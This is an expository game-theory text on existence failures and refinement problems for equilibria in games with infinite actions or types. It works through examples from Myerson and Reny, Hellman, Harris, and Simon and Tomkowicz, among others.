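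The game also has approximate equilibria without empty threats. Suppose the sender chooses $a=\varepsilon t$ and the receiver always matches the sign of $a$. Each type of sender earns $-\varepsilon$ and can never earn more than 0, so neither type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The receiver's reply is exactly optimal whatever number the sender chooses.

### What the limit loses

In a finite game, one could let $\varepsilon$ go to zero and obtain an exact equilibrium. To see what goes wrong here, one needs a definition of convergence for distributions over complete plays. A sequence of distributions $P^n$ converges weakly to $P$ if

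$$\int f\,dP^n\to\int f\,dP$$

for every bounded continuous function $f$. If $P^n$ puts all its probability on the number $1/n$, for instance, it converges weakly to the distribution that puts all its probability on 0. The probability of a positive number is 1 at every step and 0 in the limit, which is possible because "1 if the number is positive, 0 otherwise" is not a continuous function.

In the approximate equilibria with $\varepsilon=1/n$, the play $(t,a,b)$ is $(1,1/n,1)$ or $(-1,-1/n,-1)$, each with probability 1/2. The weak limit puts probability 1/2 on each of

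$$(1,0,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-1,0,-1).$$

The sender thus always chooses 0, and the receiver always matches the type. No strategy profile can produce this distribution, because a receiver who sees 0 must choose 1 with the same probability for both types and so matches the type exactly half the time.

Myerson and Reny call this effect strategic entanglement. Players coordinate on ever finer details of earlier play. In the limit, the correlation remains but the details that produced it disappear. In the signalling game, the receiver uses the sign of a tiny number to match the type.

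A different notion of convergence doesn't solve the problem. If we tracked the probability of every event, including the event that $a$ is positive, then in the limit the event $0<a<1/k$ would have probability 1/2 for every positive whole number $k$. No ordinary probability distribution can do this, because no number satisfies all these inequalities at once. Myerson and Reny (2015) make the same point in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, using a four-player game described below.

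Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber published the first example of this effect in 1985, for games in which players have private information and move only once. In a simple case, two players both see a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each chooses left if the $n$th binary digit of the number is 0, and right if it is 1, so they always agree. When $n$ is large, knowing roughly where the number lies gives almost no information about its $n$th digit. In the weak limit, therefore, both choose left with probability 1/2 and both choose right with probability 1/2, whatever the number is. But players who know only the number must randomise independently, so if each chose left with probability 1/2, they would agree only half the time.

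Manelli restored existence in signalling games by letting the sender add a message that does not directly affect payoffs. The sender in the example could then choose 0 and still reveal the type.

### A game with no Nash equilibrium

The signalling game has a Nash equilibrium because an empty threat can keep the sender away from 0. Greinecker and colleagues also describe a game in which no threat is available, because the player who needs the information also creates it.

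Ann chooses a number $a_1$ between 0 and 1, and at the same time Bob chooses $b=0$ or $b=1$. Ann then sees the product $a_1b$ and chooses $a_2=0$ or $a_2=1$. The payoffs are

$$u_A=-a_1-\lvert a_2-b\rvert,\qquad u_B=\lvert a_2-b\rvert.$$

Ann wants to match Bob's choice, and Bob wants her to fail. If Ann's first number is positive, she learns Bob's choice from the product, but this lowers her payoff by $a_1$. If her first number is 0, the product is always 0 and she learns nothing.

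Suppose there were a Nash equilibrium. Ann can choose any small $\delta>0$ and then copy Bob, which gives her $-\delta$ whatever Bob does. Her equilibrium payoff must therefore be 0, the most she can get. She gets 0 only if she chooses $a_1=0$ and always matches Bob, in which case Bob's payoff is also 0. But when $a_1=0$, Ann's second choice cannot depend on Bob's, so she chooses 1 with some fixed probability $r$. She then fails to match him with probability $r$ if he chooses 0 and with probability $1-r$ if he chooses 1. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so Bob would deviate.

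The difficulty arises even when Ann has no strategic opponent. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann can bring her expected payoff as close to 0 as she likes by choosing smaller and smaller positive numbers, but choosing 0 gives her −1/2, so her decision problem has no solution.

The payoffs in this game are continuous, and so is the signal, since a small change in $a_1$ changes the product only slightly. But the information that the signal carries changes discontinuously. Greinecker and colleagues attribute the failures of existence in games with a continuum of actions to such jumps in information.

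The game still has approximate equilibria. If Ann chooses $\varepsilon$ and then copies Bob, she can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and Bob gets 0 whatever he does. Suppose Bob chooses by tossing a fair coin. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the distribution over outcomes converges weakly to one in which Ann chooses 0 and still matches the coin every time, so her second choice and Bob's are entangled.

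### A game with observed moves and no subgame-perfect equilibrium

In each of the two games so far, a player cannot see either the type or Bob's choice, whichever matters in that game. Equilibria can also fail to exist when players see every earlier move. *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* (Harris, Reny and Robson, 1995) starts from a game of this kind, which Myerson and Reny restate with four players.

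In the first period, player 1 chooses a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and player 2 chooses L or R. Players 3 and 4 see both choices, and then each chooses L or R at the same time. The payoffs are:

- Players 3 and 4 each get $-a$ for choosing L and $a$ for choosing R.
- Player 2 gets 1 for choosing L if player 3 also chooses L, and −1 if player 3 chooses R. For choosing R, player 2 gets 2 if player 3 also chooses R, and −2 if player 3 chooses L.
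- Player 1 loses 10 if players 3 and 4 disagree. Player 1 also gains $\lvert a\rvert$ if players 2 and 3 disagree, loses $\lvert a\rvert$ if they agree, and always loses $a^2$.

After a negative $a$, players 3 and 4 both choose L, and after a positive $a$ they both choose R. Only after $a=0$ are they indifferent. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that player 2 chooses L. Whether $a$ is positive or negative, player 1 then expects

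$$a(2\lambda-1)-a^2 .$$

Choosing 0 gives player 1 a payoff of at most 0, and less than 0 if players 3 and 4 might disagree. There are three cases, none of which allows an equilibrium.

If $\lambda>1/2$, player 1's best choice is $a=\lambda-1/2$, which is positive and gives a positive payoff. Player 3 then chooses R, so player 2 gets 2 from R and −1 from L. So player 2 should never choose L, which contradicts $\lambda>1/2$.

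If $\lambda<1/2$, player 1's best choice is again $a=\lambda-1/2$, which is now negative. Player 3 chooses L, so player 2 gets 1 from L and −2 from R. Player 2 should always choose L, which is again a contradiction.

If $\lambda=1/2$, player 1's expected payoff from any $a\neq 0$ is $-a^2$, which gets arbitrarily close to 0 as $a$ approaches 0. In equilibrium player 1 must therefore get exactly 0, which requires that $a=0$ and that players 3 and 4 always agree. Since these two choose independently, they always agree only if neither randomises. Player 3 then has a fixed reply to each of L and R, so player 2 gets either 1 or −1 from L, and either 2 or −2 from R. These payoffs are never equal, so player 2 has no reason to randomise, and $\lambda$ cannot be 1/2.

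The argument relies on players 3 and 4 choosing optimally in every subgame. Without this requirement, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 0, players 2, 3 and 4 choose R, and players 3 and 4 plan to disagree after any other number. Deviating would lower player 1's payoff by almost 10.

In one approximate equilibrium, player 1 chooses $\delta$ or $-\delta$ with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 tosses a fair coin. Players 3 and 4 follow the sign of $a$, and both choose L if $a=0$. Player 2 expects 0 from either choice, while player 1 gets $-\delta^2$ and could gain at most $\delta^2$ by deviating. Myerson and Reny (2014) observe that if player 1 can choose only the nonzero multiples of $1/m$ between −1 and 1, these strategies with $\delta=1/m$ form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

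As $\delta$ goes to zero, player 1's number tends to 0, but players 3 and 4 still both choose L half the time and both choose R half the time. After $a=0$, they have nothing to coordinate on. Myerson and Reny note that this entanglement occurs along every sequence of subgame-perfect $\varepsilon$-equilibria as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. A public coin toss before the second period would let players 3 and 4 coordinate again, and Harris and colleagues use such tosses to restore existence in a large class of games.

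*The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves* (Harris, 1990) gives an earlier, longer example about a greyhound race. Two punters each choose the size of an injection, $a$ and $b$, and both dogs receive the total, $a+b$. The dogs then choose their finishing times, and two referees each name a winner. The punters each want both referees to name their favoured dog, and want to contribute as little as possible. When $a+b$ is positive, both dogs randomise over a continuum of times and never tie, so the referees agree. Each dog wins half the time, so on average each punter loses only the cost of the injection.

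When $a+b$ is 0, both dogs finish at exactly 1/2 and the referees are indifferent. Suppose one referee names the first dog with probability $p$ and the other does so with probability $q$. The punters get $2pq-1$ and $2(1-p)(1-q)-1$. At least one of these is negative, so that punter would rather pay for a tiny injection. But any positive injection is worse than an injection half its size, so there is no equilibrium.

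Harris explained why a two-period counterexample needs at least two players in each period. If only one player moved in the second period, that player could randomise over any choices they were indifferent between, and a known existence theorem would cover the first period. If only one player moved in the first period, that player could always find a best choice. Harris did not know whether two players in each period would be enough, but the four-player game shows that they are.

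### Types from a continuum, and strategies without averages

A continuum of types can prevent equilibrium even when each player moves once and has only two actions. The obstacle in these games is a technical requirement that strategies be measurable. Suppose a player's type is an endless sequence of fair coin tosses. A set of sequences is measurable if, for any tolerance, some condition on finitely many tosses matches it except with probability below that tolerance. A strategy that never randomises is measurable if the set of types taking each action is measurable.

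If a player's strategy is not measurable, one cannot assign probabilities to that player's actions, so the other players' expected payoffs may be undefined. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, notes that nobody can construct such a strategy explicitly. Non-measurable strategies might still be acceptable in a game where each type can compute its own payoff, but Hellman and Levy, in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, show how to enlarge such a game by adding a player whose payoff is an average of the others' actions over all their types. This player's payoff is undefined when the others' strategies are not measurable, so the enlarged game has no equilibrium of any kind.

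Robert Simon found the first game of this type in 2003. It has three players, each with finitely many actions. *Locally Finite Knowledge Structures* (Simon 2011) describes the game as having equilibria, none of which is measurable. Simon later told Hellman that it has measurable $\varepsilon$-equilibria for every $\varepsilon>0$. Hellman then constructed a two-player game with no measurable equilibria, exact or approximate.

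### How Hellman's game works

Chance draws a positive whole number $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, and an infinite sequence $x=(x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)$ of fair coin tosses, each recorded as 1 or −1. One player receives the message $(n,x)$ and the other receives $(n+1,Sx)$, where $Sx$ is $x$ without its first toss. The same player always receives the odd-numbered message. Each player then chooses U or D.

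Only the player with the lower-numbered message has anything at stake. That player's payoff is three times the number in this table:

| Own action | $x_0=1$, other plays U | $x_0=1$, other plays D | $x_0=-1$, other plays U | $x_0=-1$, other plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |

A player who receives $(n,x)$, with $n>1$, considers three cases equally likely. The other player holds either $(n+1,Sx)$ or a message numbered $n-1$ whose sequence is $x$ with 1 or −1 added in front. In the last two cases the player's own payoff is 0 whatever it does, so it needs to consider only the first. The factor of three offsets that case's probability of 1/3.

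Let $p$ be the probability that the holder of $(n+1,Sx)$ plays U. U is better than D by $p-0.3$ if $x_0=1$, and by $0.7-p$ if $x_0=-1$. So when the other player's action is certain, the best reply is to copy it if $x_0=1$ and do the opposite if $x_0=-1$.

In an exact measurable equilibrium, almost no type can randomise. A type with $x_0=1$ is indifferent only if $p=0.3$, and one with $x_0=-1$ only if $p=0.7$. Given $Sx$, both values of $x_0$ are equally likely, but at most one of these two types can be indifferent, and neither can be unless the holder of $(n+1,Sx)$ randomises. So the share of types numbered $n$ that randomise is at most half the share of those numbered $n+1$. Applying this bound $k$ times shows that the share is at most $2^{-k}$ for every $k$, so it is zero.

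Now write $c_n(x)=1$ if the type $(n,x)$ plays U and −1 if it plays D. The rule about copying gives

$$c_n(x)=x_0\,c_{n+1}(Sx)=x_0x_1\,c_{n+2}(S^2x)=\dots=x_0x_1\cdots x_j\;c_{n+j+1}(S^{j+1}x)$$

for every $j$, and for almost every sequence. The last factor does not depend on $x_j$, so reversing the single toss $x_j$ reverses the player's action. This is true of every toss in the sequence, however late.

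No measurable strategy can have this property. If the set of sequences leading to U were measurable, one could predict the action from the first $j$ tosses, for some $j$, with an error probability below 1/4. But two sequences that differ only in the next toss, $x_j$, give the same prediction and lead to opposite actions, so the prediction is wrong for exactly one of them. The two sequences are equally likely, so the error probability is 1/2.

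The same argument rules out approximate equilibria in which every type comes within $\varepsilon$ of its best payoff, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/100. Whatever $p$ is, it differs from 0.3 or 0.7 by at least 0.2, so at least one of the two types facing it prefers one action by at least 0.2. That type can play the worse action with probability at most $5\varepsilon$, so at most 0.05. If the other player's action is at least 95 per cent certain, both types prefer one action by at least 0.25. The halving argument then shows that almost every type plays one particular action with probability at least 95 per cent, and reversing a toss switches that action to the other one. Hellman notes that small changes in the payoffs do not restore an equilibrium.

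One can still describe a non-measurable equilibrium. If the action for one message is chosen arbitrarily, the rule gives the actions for the next message, for the messages that could precede it, and so on through a countable family of connected messages. There are uncountably many such families, and each needs its own arbitrary starting choice. Hellman and Levy trace the failure to these choices, because no measurable set contains exactly one message from each family.

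### Mistakes by rare types

Hellman's result concerns approximate equilibria in which every type plays nearly optimally. The ordinary definition of $\varepsilon$-equilibrium is weaker because it counts only expected payoffs from the start of the game, so rare types can make large mistakes. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria* that Hellman's game has approximate equilibria in this weaker sense for every $\varepsilon>0$.

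To construct one, choose a large number $N$. Let every type numbered $N$ or above play U, and let the lower-numbered types follow the copying rule. Each action then depends on at most $N-1$ tosses, so the strategies are measurable. Only types numbered $N$ or above with $x_0=-1$ make a mistake, and the average loss from their mistakes is $0.9/2^N$, which is less than 0.001 when $N=10$. Simon and Tomkowicz compare these rare, foolish types to a firewall because their mistakes stop the chain of dependence on later tosses.

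Their own three-player game does not allow a firewall. It replaces the sequence of tosses with a binary tree that has a toss at every branching point. One player's action should change if any one of three things changes: the toss at the root, or what that player would do at either of the two subtrees below it. The other two players pass on the information about the subtrees, and their payoffs prevent the first player from leaving both of them indifferent at once.

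A mistake at one link of a chain cuts off everything beyond it, but the types needed to cut off the rest of a binary tree would not be rare, because more than half the branching points down to any given level lie on the last level. Simon and Tomkowicz prove that in any measurable profile in which no player can gain more than 1/1000 on average, the players follow the rule at all but 0.4 per cent of trees. For someone who knew every toss down to a given level, the first player's less likely action would then have an average probability of at least 1/3, however deep the level. But for a measurable strategy, this average would have to shrink to zero as the level deepened. The game therefore has no measurable approximate equilibrium for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/1000, even in the weaker sense, although it has non-measurable exact equilibria.

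In these games each type knows too precisely what another player's type might be. Milgrom and Weber had proved that an equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous and players have absolutely continuous information, meaning that the joint distribution of types has a density with respect to the product of its marginals. Hellman's game has no such density. A player's message leaves only three possibilities, out of a continuum, for the other player's message, and those three together would have probability zero if the types were independent. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, show that the corresponding condition on beliefs also fails in a simplified version by Amanda Friedenberg and Martin Meier, where each type is certain of the other player's type.

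| Game | What is infinite | What does not exist | Approximate equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling game | sender's numbers | sequentially rational equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium exists) | yes, with the receiver exactly optimal after every number |
| Ann and Bob | Ann's first number | Nash equilibrium | yes |
| Four players, two periods | player 1's numbers | subgame-perfect equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium exists) | yes, in every subgame |
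| Simon's three-player game of 2003 | types | measurable equilibrium | yes |
| Hellman's two-player game | types | measurable equilibrium | only if rare types may make large mistakes |
| Simon and Tomkowicz's three-player game | types | measurable equilibrium | no measurable ones for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/1000 |

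## Why trembles, conditional beliefs and finite grids fail in infinite games

In the games of the last section, no strategy profile meets the definition of an equilibrium. Infinite games also raise the separate problem of how to define equilibrium. Many of them have reasonable equilibria, but these are hard to separate from equilibria that rely on irrational play off the equilibrium path. Trembles separate the two in finite games, but the obvious ways of extending trembles to a continuum either admit unreasonable equilibria or exclude reasonable ones.

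### Full support

Since a distribution can give positive probability to at most countably many actions, no player can tremble towards every number in an interval at once. Full support is a weaker requirement, which a strategy meets if it gives positive probability to every nonempty open set of actions, and therefore to every interval, however short. The uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 has full support, and mixing a little of it into any behaviour strategy produces a full-support strategy close to the original. One can then apply the conditional test from finite games to sets of signals, requiring that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating given any set that has positive probability. Myerson and Reny call a full-support profile that passes this test a full conditional $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, and show with a simple game that such a profile may not be subgame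 perfect.

Nature draws $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Player 1 sees $\theta$ and chooses a number $x$ in the same interval. Player 2 sees $\theta$ and $x$ and chooses $y$. Both players get 1 if $\theta=x=y$ and 0 otherwise. If player 1 matches nature's draw, player 2 should match it too, so in every subgame-perfect equilibrium both players get 1.

Now suppose that both players ignore what they have seen and choose uniformly at random. This profile has full support, and both players get 0. Player 1 cannot gain by choosing $x=\theta$, because player 2 would still choose at random. Player 2 would gain by choosing $y=\theta$ after seeing $x=\theta$, but this event has probability zero, so the test does not cover it. Given any set of signals with positive probability, $x\neq\theta$ almost surely, so player 2 cannot gain by deviating. The profile therefore passes the test even with $\varepsilon=0$.

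Myerson and Reny partly defend such equilibria. They prove that, for any full-support profile, one can add arbitrarily small local errors to the players' actions so that no deviation gives positive probability to an event that had probability zero without it. If player 1 aims at $\theta$ but hits a random number within $\delta$ of it, an exact match has probability zero, so player 2's reply to it doesn't matter. But this defence assumes that players cannot carry out their choices exactly, and in this game such errors lose them the whole payoff.

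The payoffs in this example are discontinuous, but the problem also arises with continuous payoffs. In a three-player game from Myerson and Reny, players 1 and 2 choose numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, with player 2 seeing $x$ first. Nature then draws $\theta$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Player 3 sees $\theta(x+y)$ and guesses $\theta$, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, while players 1 and 2 get the opposite. Player 3 learns $\theta$ unless $x$ and $y$ are both 0, so player 2's expected payoff jumps at that point. Subgame perfection requires players 1 and 2 to choose 0, because player 2 should choose 0 after seeing $x=0$. But if both choose uniformly at random, the profile passes the full-support test even though player 3 always guesses correctly.

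In the games that Greinecker and colleagues study, information varies continuously with actions, and tests based on full support are enough. Even in these games, mixing a full-support plan with another plan can destroy full support. Suppose a player chooses a number between 0 and 1 twice. One plan is to choose uniformly both times, and another is to choose 0 and then repeat it. If the player tosses a fair coin to pick a plan, the first number is 0 with probability 1/2, but after a 0 the second number is certain to be 0 as well.

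### Trembling only the players

We could use a different set of trembles for each test, instead of one set for all actions. To check player 2's behaviour after the signal 0.3, for example, we let other players tremble towards whatever action produces exactly 0.3. Each signal that an action can produce then has positive probability in some test. But these tests treat players' choices and chance differently, and Myerson and Reny give a game in which no equilibrium passes all of them.

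Nature draws $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and player 1 chooses either $x=-1$ or a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Player 2 then sees a number $s$, which is $x$ if player 1 chose a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ if player 1 chose −1. Player 2 does not know which of the two it is seeing, and chooses $y=1$ or $y=-1$. The payoffs are

$$u_1=-x,\qquad u_2=\left(x+\tfrac12\right)y .$$

Choosing −1 gives player 1 a payoff of 1, and any other choice gives 0 or less. Player 2 should choose $y=-1$ if $x=-1$, and $y=1$ otherwise. So in every Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses −1 and player 2 chooses −1 after almost every signal.

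Suppose we test player 2's reply to the signal 0.3 by letting player 1 choose 0.3 with a small probability $\delta$. Nature draws exactly 0.3 with probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x=-1\mid s=0.3)=\frac{(1-\delta)\cdot 0}{(1-\delta)\cdot 0+\delta}=0 .$$

However small $\delta$ is, player 2 must conclude that player 1 deviated and choose $y=1$. The same argument applies to every other number between 0 and 1. A strategy that passes all the tests must therefore always choose 1, which gives player 2 a payoff of −1/2 when player 1 chooses −1, whereas always choosing −1 would give 1/2.

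This does not happen when nature draws from a finite list. With $m$ equally likely numbers, the two zeros in the formula become $1/m$, and as $\delta$ goes to zero, player 2 becomes certain that the signal came from nature. With a continuum, nature's probability of drawing 0.3 is zero however large or small the tremble is.

Player 2's resulting beliefs after each signal also do not average to its belief before the signal. Player 2 assigns probability 0 to $x=-1$ given any single signal, but probability 1 before seeing the signal. Myerson and Reny note that limits of Bayesian beliefs always average correctly over finitely many sets of signals, but need not do so over infinitely many single signals. Many applied papers on signalling games specify beliefs one signal at a time and implicitly assume that these determine all other beliefs.

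Such tests can also select an equilibrium for no good reason. Myerson and Reny describe a second game in which player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 then also chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. If both choose L, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If both choose R, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. Otherwise both get nothing. Player 2 also sees an irrelevant number, which nature draws if player 1 chose L and player 1 picks if it chose R. This number should not affect the equilibria. But if only players tremble, player 2 must conclude from any number that player 1 chose R, so the only equilibrium left is the one player 1 prefers, in which both choose R.

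The natural response is to let nature tremble as well, as Myerson and Reny do in their own solution. This requires deciding how nature's trembles may relate different chance events, which ordinary probability theory does not settle.

### Beliefs given an event of probability zero

One could instead take beliefs directly from conditional probabilities, without trembles. Bayes' rule in its usual form is too weak for this, as Jung shows with a signalling model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender's type $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The sender reports a number $s$, and a receiver chooses an action $a$. The receiver's payoff is $-(\theta-a)^2$ and the sender's is $-(\theta-a-b)^2$, so the sender's ideal action is $\theta-b$.

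Let $b=0.1$, and suppose the sender always reports its type. The receiver believes that the type is 0.1 below the report, or 0 if the report is below 0.1, and acts optimally given this belief. Telling the truth is optimal for the sender, because it gets the action it wants whenever that action is available. But the receiver's belief is wrong almost every time, although no one has deviated, and the profile is not even a Nash equilibrium. The profile and belief still satisfy a definition that requires Bayes' rule "whenever possible", because each report has probability zero and the rule never applies. Bayes' formula for densities does not help either, since a truthful sender puts all the probability on the line $s=\theta$, so the joint distribution of type and report has no density.

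Jung therefore replaces Bayes' rule with a regular conditional probability. This is a family of beliefs $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$ that gives the correct result when averaged over signals:

$$P(\theta\in B,\ s\in A)=\int_A \mu(B\mid s)\,P(ds)$$

for every measurable set $B$ of types and $A$ of signals. Take both sets to be the interval from 0.5 to 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.1, but the receiver's mistaken beliefs put the type between 0.4 and 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0. The equation rules these beliefs out.

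Jung defines a perfect regular equilibrium as a sequentially rational assessment whose beliefs satisfy this equation from each period to the next. Jung proves that every such equilibrium is subgame perfect in multi-period games with observed actions, even with a continuum of types and actions. In finite games, the definition reduces to a simplified perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which omits the condition that players cannot signal what they do not know. The definition does not restore existence, because no strategy profile in the signalling game of the last section is sequentially rational under any belief system.

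Regular conditional probabilities also leave some beliefs undetermined. Changing $\mu(\cdot\mid s)$ on a set of signals with total probability zero changes none of the integrals, but a player may be able to produce such a signal deliberately.

An example by Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame, which Myerson and Reny discuss, shows the consequences. Nature independently draws a sign $\theta$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a number $\omega$, uniform between 0 and 1. Player 1 sees $\omega$ and chooses a number $a$ in the same interval. Player 2 sees $\theta\lvert a-\omega\rvert$ and chooses $b$ from −1, 0 and 1. The payoffs are $-\lvert b\rvert$ for player 1 and $-(b-\theta)^2$ for player 2. Player 1 therefore wants to hide the sign, and can do so by choosing $a=\omega$, so that player 2 always sees 0. Without information about the sign, player 2's best choice is $b=0$.

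Suppose instead that player 1 always chooses 1, and that player 2 chooses 1 after a positive signal and −1 after a negative or zero signal. The signal 0 now has probability zero, so the equation allows player 2 to treat it as proof that the sign is negative. Player 1 could produce this signal for certain by choosing $a=\omega$, but has no reason to, because player 2 would reply with −1.

Looking at signals close to 0 does not determine the missing belief, because the answer depends on which intervals we shrink to 0. In this profile the signal is uniform between −1 and 1. Given that it lies between $-h$ and $h$, the two signs are equally likely for every $h$, which suggests a belief of 1/2. Given that it lies between $-h$ and 0, the sign is certainly negative.

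Player 2's inference looks unreasonable because nature draws the sign independently of everything else. Under Watson's plain consistency, this independence would keep the belief at 1/2. But Myerson and Reny point out that the objection may depend on how one describes the game. Nature could instead draw a single number uniformly from [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2] and show player 1 only its absolute value. The strategic situation would be the same, but the sign would no longer be a separate variable that could be called independent.

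The same gap appears when nature trembles. In another of Myerson and Reny's examples, nature draws $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ independently and uniformly between −1 and 3. Player 1 sees $\theta_1$ and chooses $x=1$ or $x=-1$. Player 2 sees only $x$ and chooses $y=1$ or $y=-1$. The payoffs are $xy$ for player 1 and $\theta_2y$ for player 2. No one learns anything about $\theta_2$, whose mean is 1, so player 2 should always choose $y=1$, and player 1 should therefore always choose $x=1$.

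Yet in one profile, player 1 chooses −1 unless $\theta_1$ is exactly −1, and player 2 replies to $x=1$ with −1. Player 2 infers from $x=1$ that $\theta_1=-1$, and believes that $\theta_2$ is also −1 in that case. The joint distribution allows this belief because it determines the distribution of $\theta_2$ given $\theta_1$ only for almost every value of $\theta_1$. A small tremble by nature towards the point $(-1,-1)$ would produce the same belief.

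### Why limits of beliefs do not help

The existence proof for finite games relies on limits of beliefs. With a continuum of signals, beliefs can converge in several ways. Greinecker and colleagues write that no topology on conditional beliefs is both fine enough to capture sequential rationality and coarse enough to be compact, which would guarantee that limits exist.

A signalling game shows the conflict. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends a number between 0 and 1. The receiver sees the number and either guesses the state, earning 1 if right and 0 if wrong, or takes a safe payoff of 0.7. In the $n$th strategy profile, the sender picks at random from the numbers whose $n$th binary digit equals the state, and the receiver learns the state from that digit and guesses correctly.

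As $n$ grows, the digit changes more rapidly from one number to the next. If we judge convergence by averages over intervals of signals, the receiver's belief converges to 1/2 and its behaviour converges to guessing each state half the time. But guessing earns only 1/2 under that belief, which is less than the safe payoff, so the limit of these optimal replies is not optimal.

If we instead require beliefs to converge separately at every signal, this sequence has no convergent subsequence, because whichever infinite set of digit positions we pick, some numbers have digits that alternate forever at those positions. Even this stricter requirement may be too weak to preserve rationality, according to an example for large signalling games that Greinecker and colleagues cite from Andrés Perea y Monsuwé, Mathijs Jansen and Hans Peters. Greinecker and colleagues could construct beliefs for each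 of the approximate equilibria they use, but found no useful limit beliefs that guarantee exact sequential rationality.

### Finite grids

The remaining natural approach is to replace each continuum with a fine grid, find the sequential equilibria of the resulting finite game, and take their limit as the grid becomes finer. *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* says that economists who lacked a theory of trembles for infinite games generally tended to do this, and mentions models of credit markets and public goods. But a grid can create information that players would not have in the original game.

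In Myerson and Reny's example, nature draws $\theta=1$ with probability 1/4 and $\theta=2$ with probability 3/4. Player 1 chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 without knowing $\theta$. Player 2 sees $x^\theta$, which is $x$ or $x^2$, and guesses $\theta$. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 guesses 1 | Player 2 guesses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta=1$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $\theta=2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

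Player 1 wants player 2 to guess 1. Suppose player 1 can choose only 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. If player 1 chooses 3/4, player 2 sees either 3/4 or 9/16. The signal 3/4 proves that $\theta=1$, because no number on the grid has 3/4 as its square. Player 2 must guess 1 after seeing 3/4, which gives player 1 a payoff of at least 1/4. The same is true of the largest number below 1 on any finite grid.

Player 1 cannot get more than 1/4 in equilibrium. Choosing 0 or 1 reveals nothing about $\theta$, so if player 1 chose either with positive probability, player 2 would guess 2 after that signal, and player 1 would get 0 from a choice that must be optimal in equilibrium. Player 1 therefore uses only numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the smallest. Since $x^2<x$, player 2 can see $x^2$ only if $\theta=2$, and so guesses 2. Choosing $x$ thus earns player 1 at most 1/4. Every subgame-perfect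 equilibrium on every grid with a number strictly between 0 and 1 gives player 1 exactly 1/4.

In the original game, player 1 could choose $\sqrt{3/4}$, or about 0.866, instead of 3/4. Player 2 would then see 3/4 whenever $\theta=2$ and wrongly guess 1, so player 1 would get at least 3/4. A finer grid doesn't help, because it never contains the square root of its largest number below 1.

Every Nash equilibrium of the original game gives player 1 a payoff of 0. To see this, let $A$ be the probability that $\theta=1$ and player 2 guesses 1, and let $B$ be the probability that $\theta=2$ and player 2 guesses 1. Player 1's payoff is $A+B$. Since player 2 could always guess 2 instead, optimality requires $A\ge B$. Now let player 1 replace each choice $x$ with $\sqrt{x}$. When $\theta=2$, player 2 sees what it would previously have seen when $\theta=1$, and so guesses 1 with probability $A/(1/4)=4A$.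 The deviation therefore earns at least $\tfrac34\cdot4A=3A$, and in equilibrium

$$3A\ \le\ A+B\ \le\ 2A .$$

This is possible only if $A=0$, and then $B=0$ as well. In one such equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 always guesses 2. The payoff of 1/4 does not approach 0 as the grid becomes finer.

Using a finite list of strategies instead of a finite list of actions can fail too. In Myerson and Reny's version of a market for used goods, the seller's cost $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the good is worth $1.5\theta$ to the buyer, who sees only the price. One can add to any finite list of the seller's strategies a pricing rule whose price lies between $\theta$ and $1.5\theta$ for all but the lowest costs. If the rule uses only finitely many prices, and the other strategies use none of them with positive probability, the buyer can safely accept them all. For instance, the seller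 might ask 1.1 when the cost is between 0.8 and 1. In the original game, a seller with a cost of 0.1 would also ask 1.1. The finite game rules this out only because its list does not include the strategy of always asking the highest acceptable price.

Grids can also miss equilibria. Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025), in *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, cite a game with a completely mixed Nash equilibrium that is not a limit of solutions for any finite approximation.

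Finite grids work in some classes of games. *The never-a-weak-best-response test in infinite signaling games* gives conditions under which limits of equilibrium outcomes of finite signalling games are equilibrium outcomes of the infinite game. Vida, Honryo and Āzacis (2026) show in *Simple forward induction in monotonic multi-sender signaling games* that the one outcome their concept selects in infinite monotonic signalling games is the limit of stable outcomes of finite games. Myerson and Reny tried many ways of choosing finite approximations for general multi-stage games and found none that always works.

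### Trembles in one-shot games

Trembles are more useful when all players move once and simultaneously. Because no one observes anyone else's action, trembles only have to test whether a strategy is still a good choice when the others make small mistakes, and do not have to generate beliefs about past play. If payoffs are continuous, nearby actions earn nearly the same, and full support is a natural requirement.

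Simon and Stinchcombe (1995), in *Equilibrium Refinement for Infinite Normal-Form Games*, compare three ways of extending Selten's trembling-hand perfection to infinite games. In the first two, players use full-support strategies that are approximately optimal against one another. The strong approach requires each player to put nearly all probability on exact best responses, while the weak approach also allows strategies close to best responses. The third approach takes limits of finite games. Simon and Stinchcombe conclude that the strong approach best respects the structure of infinite games.

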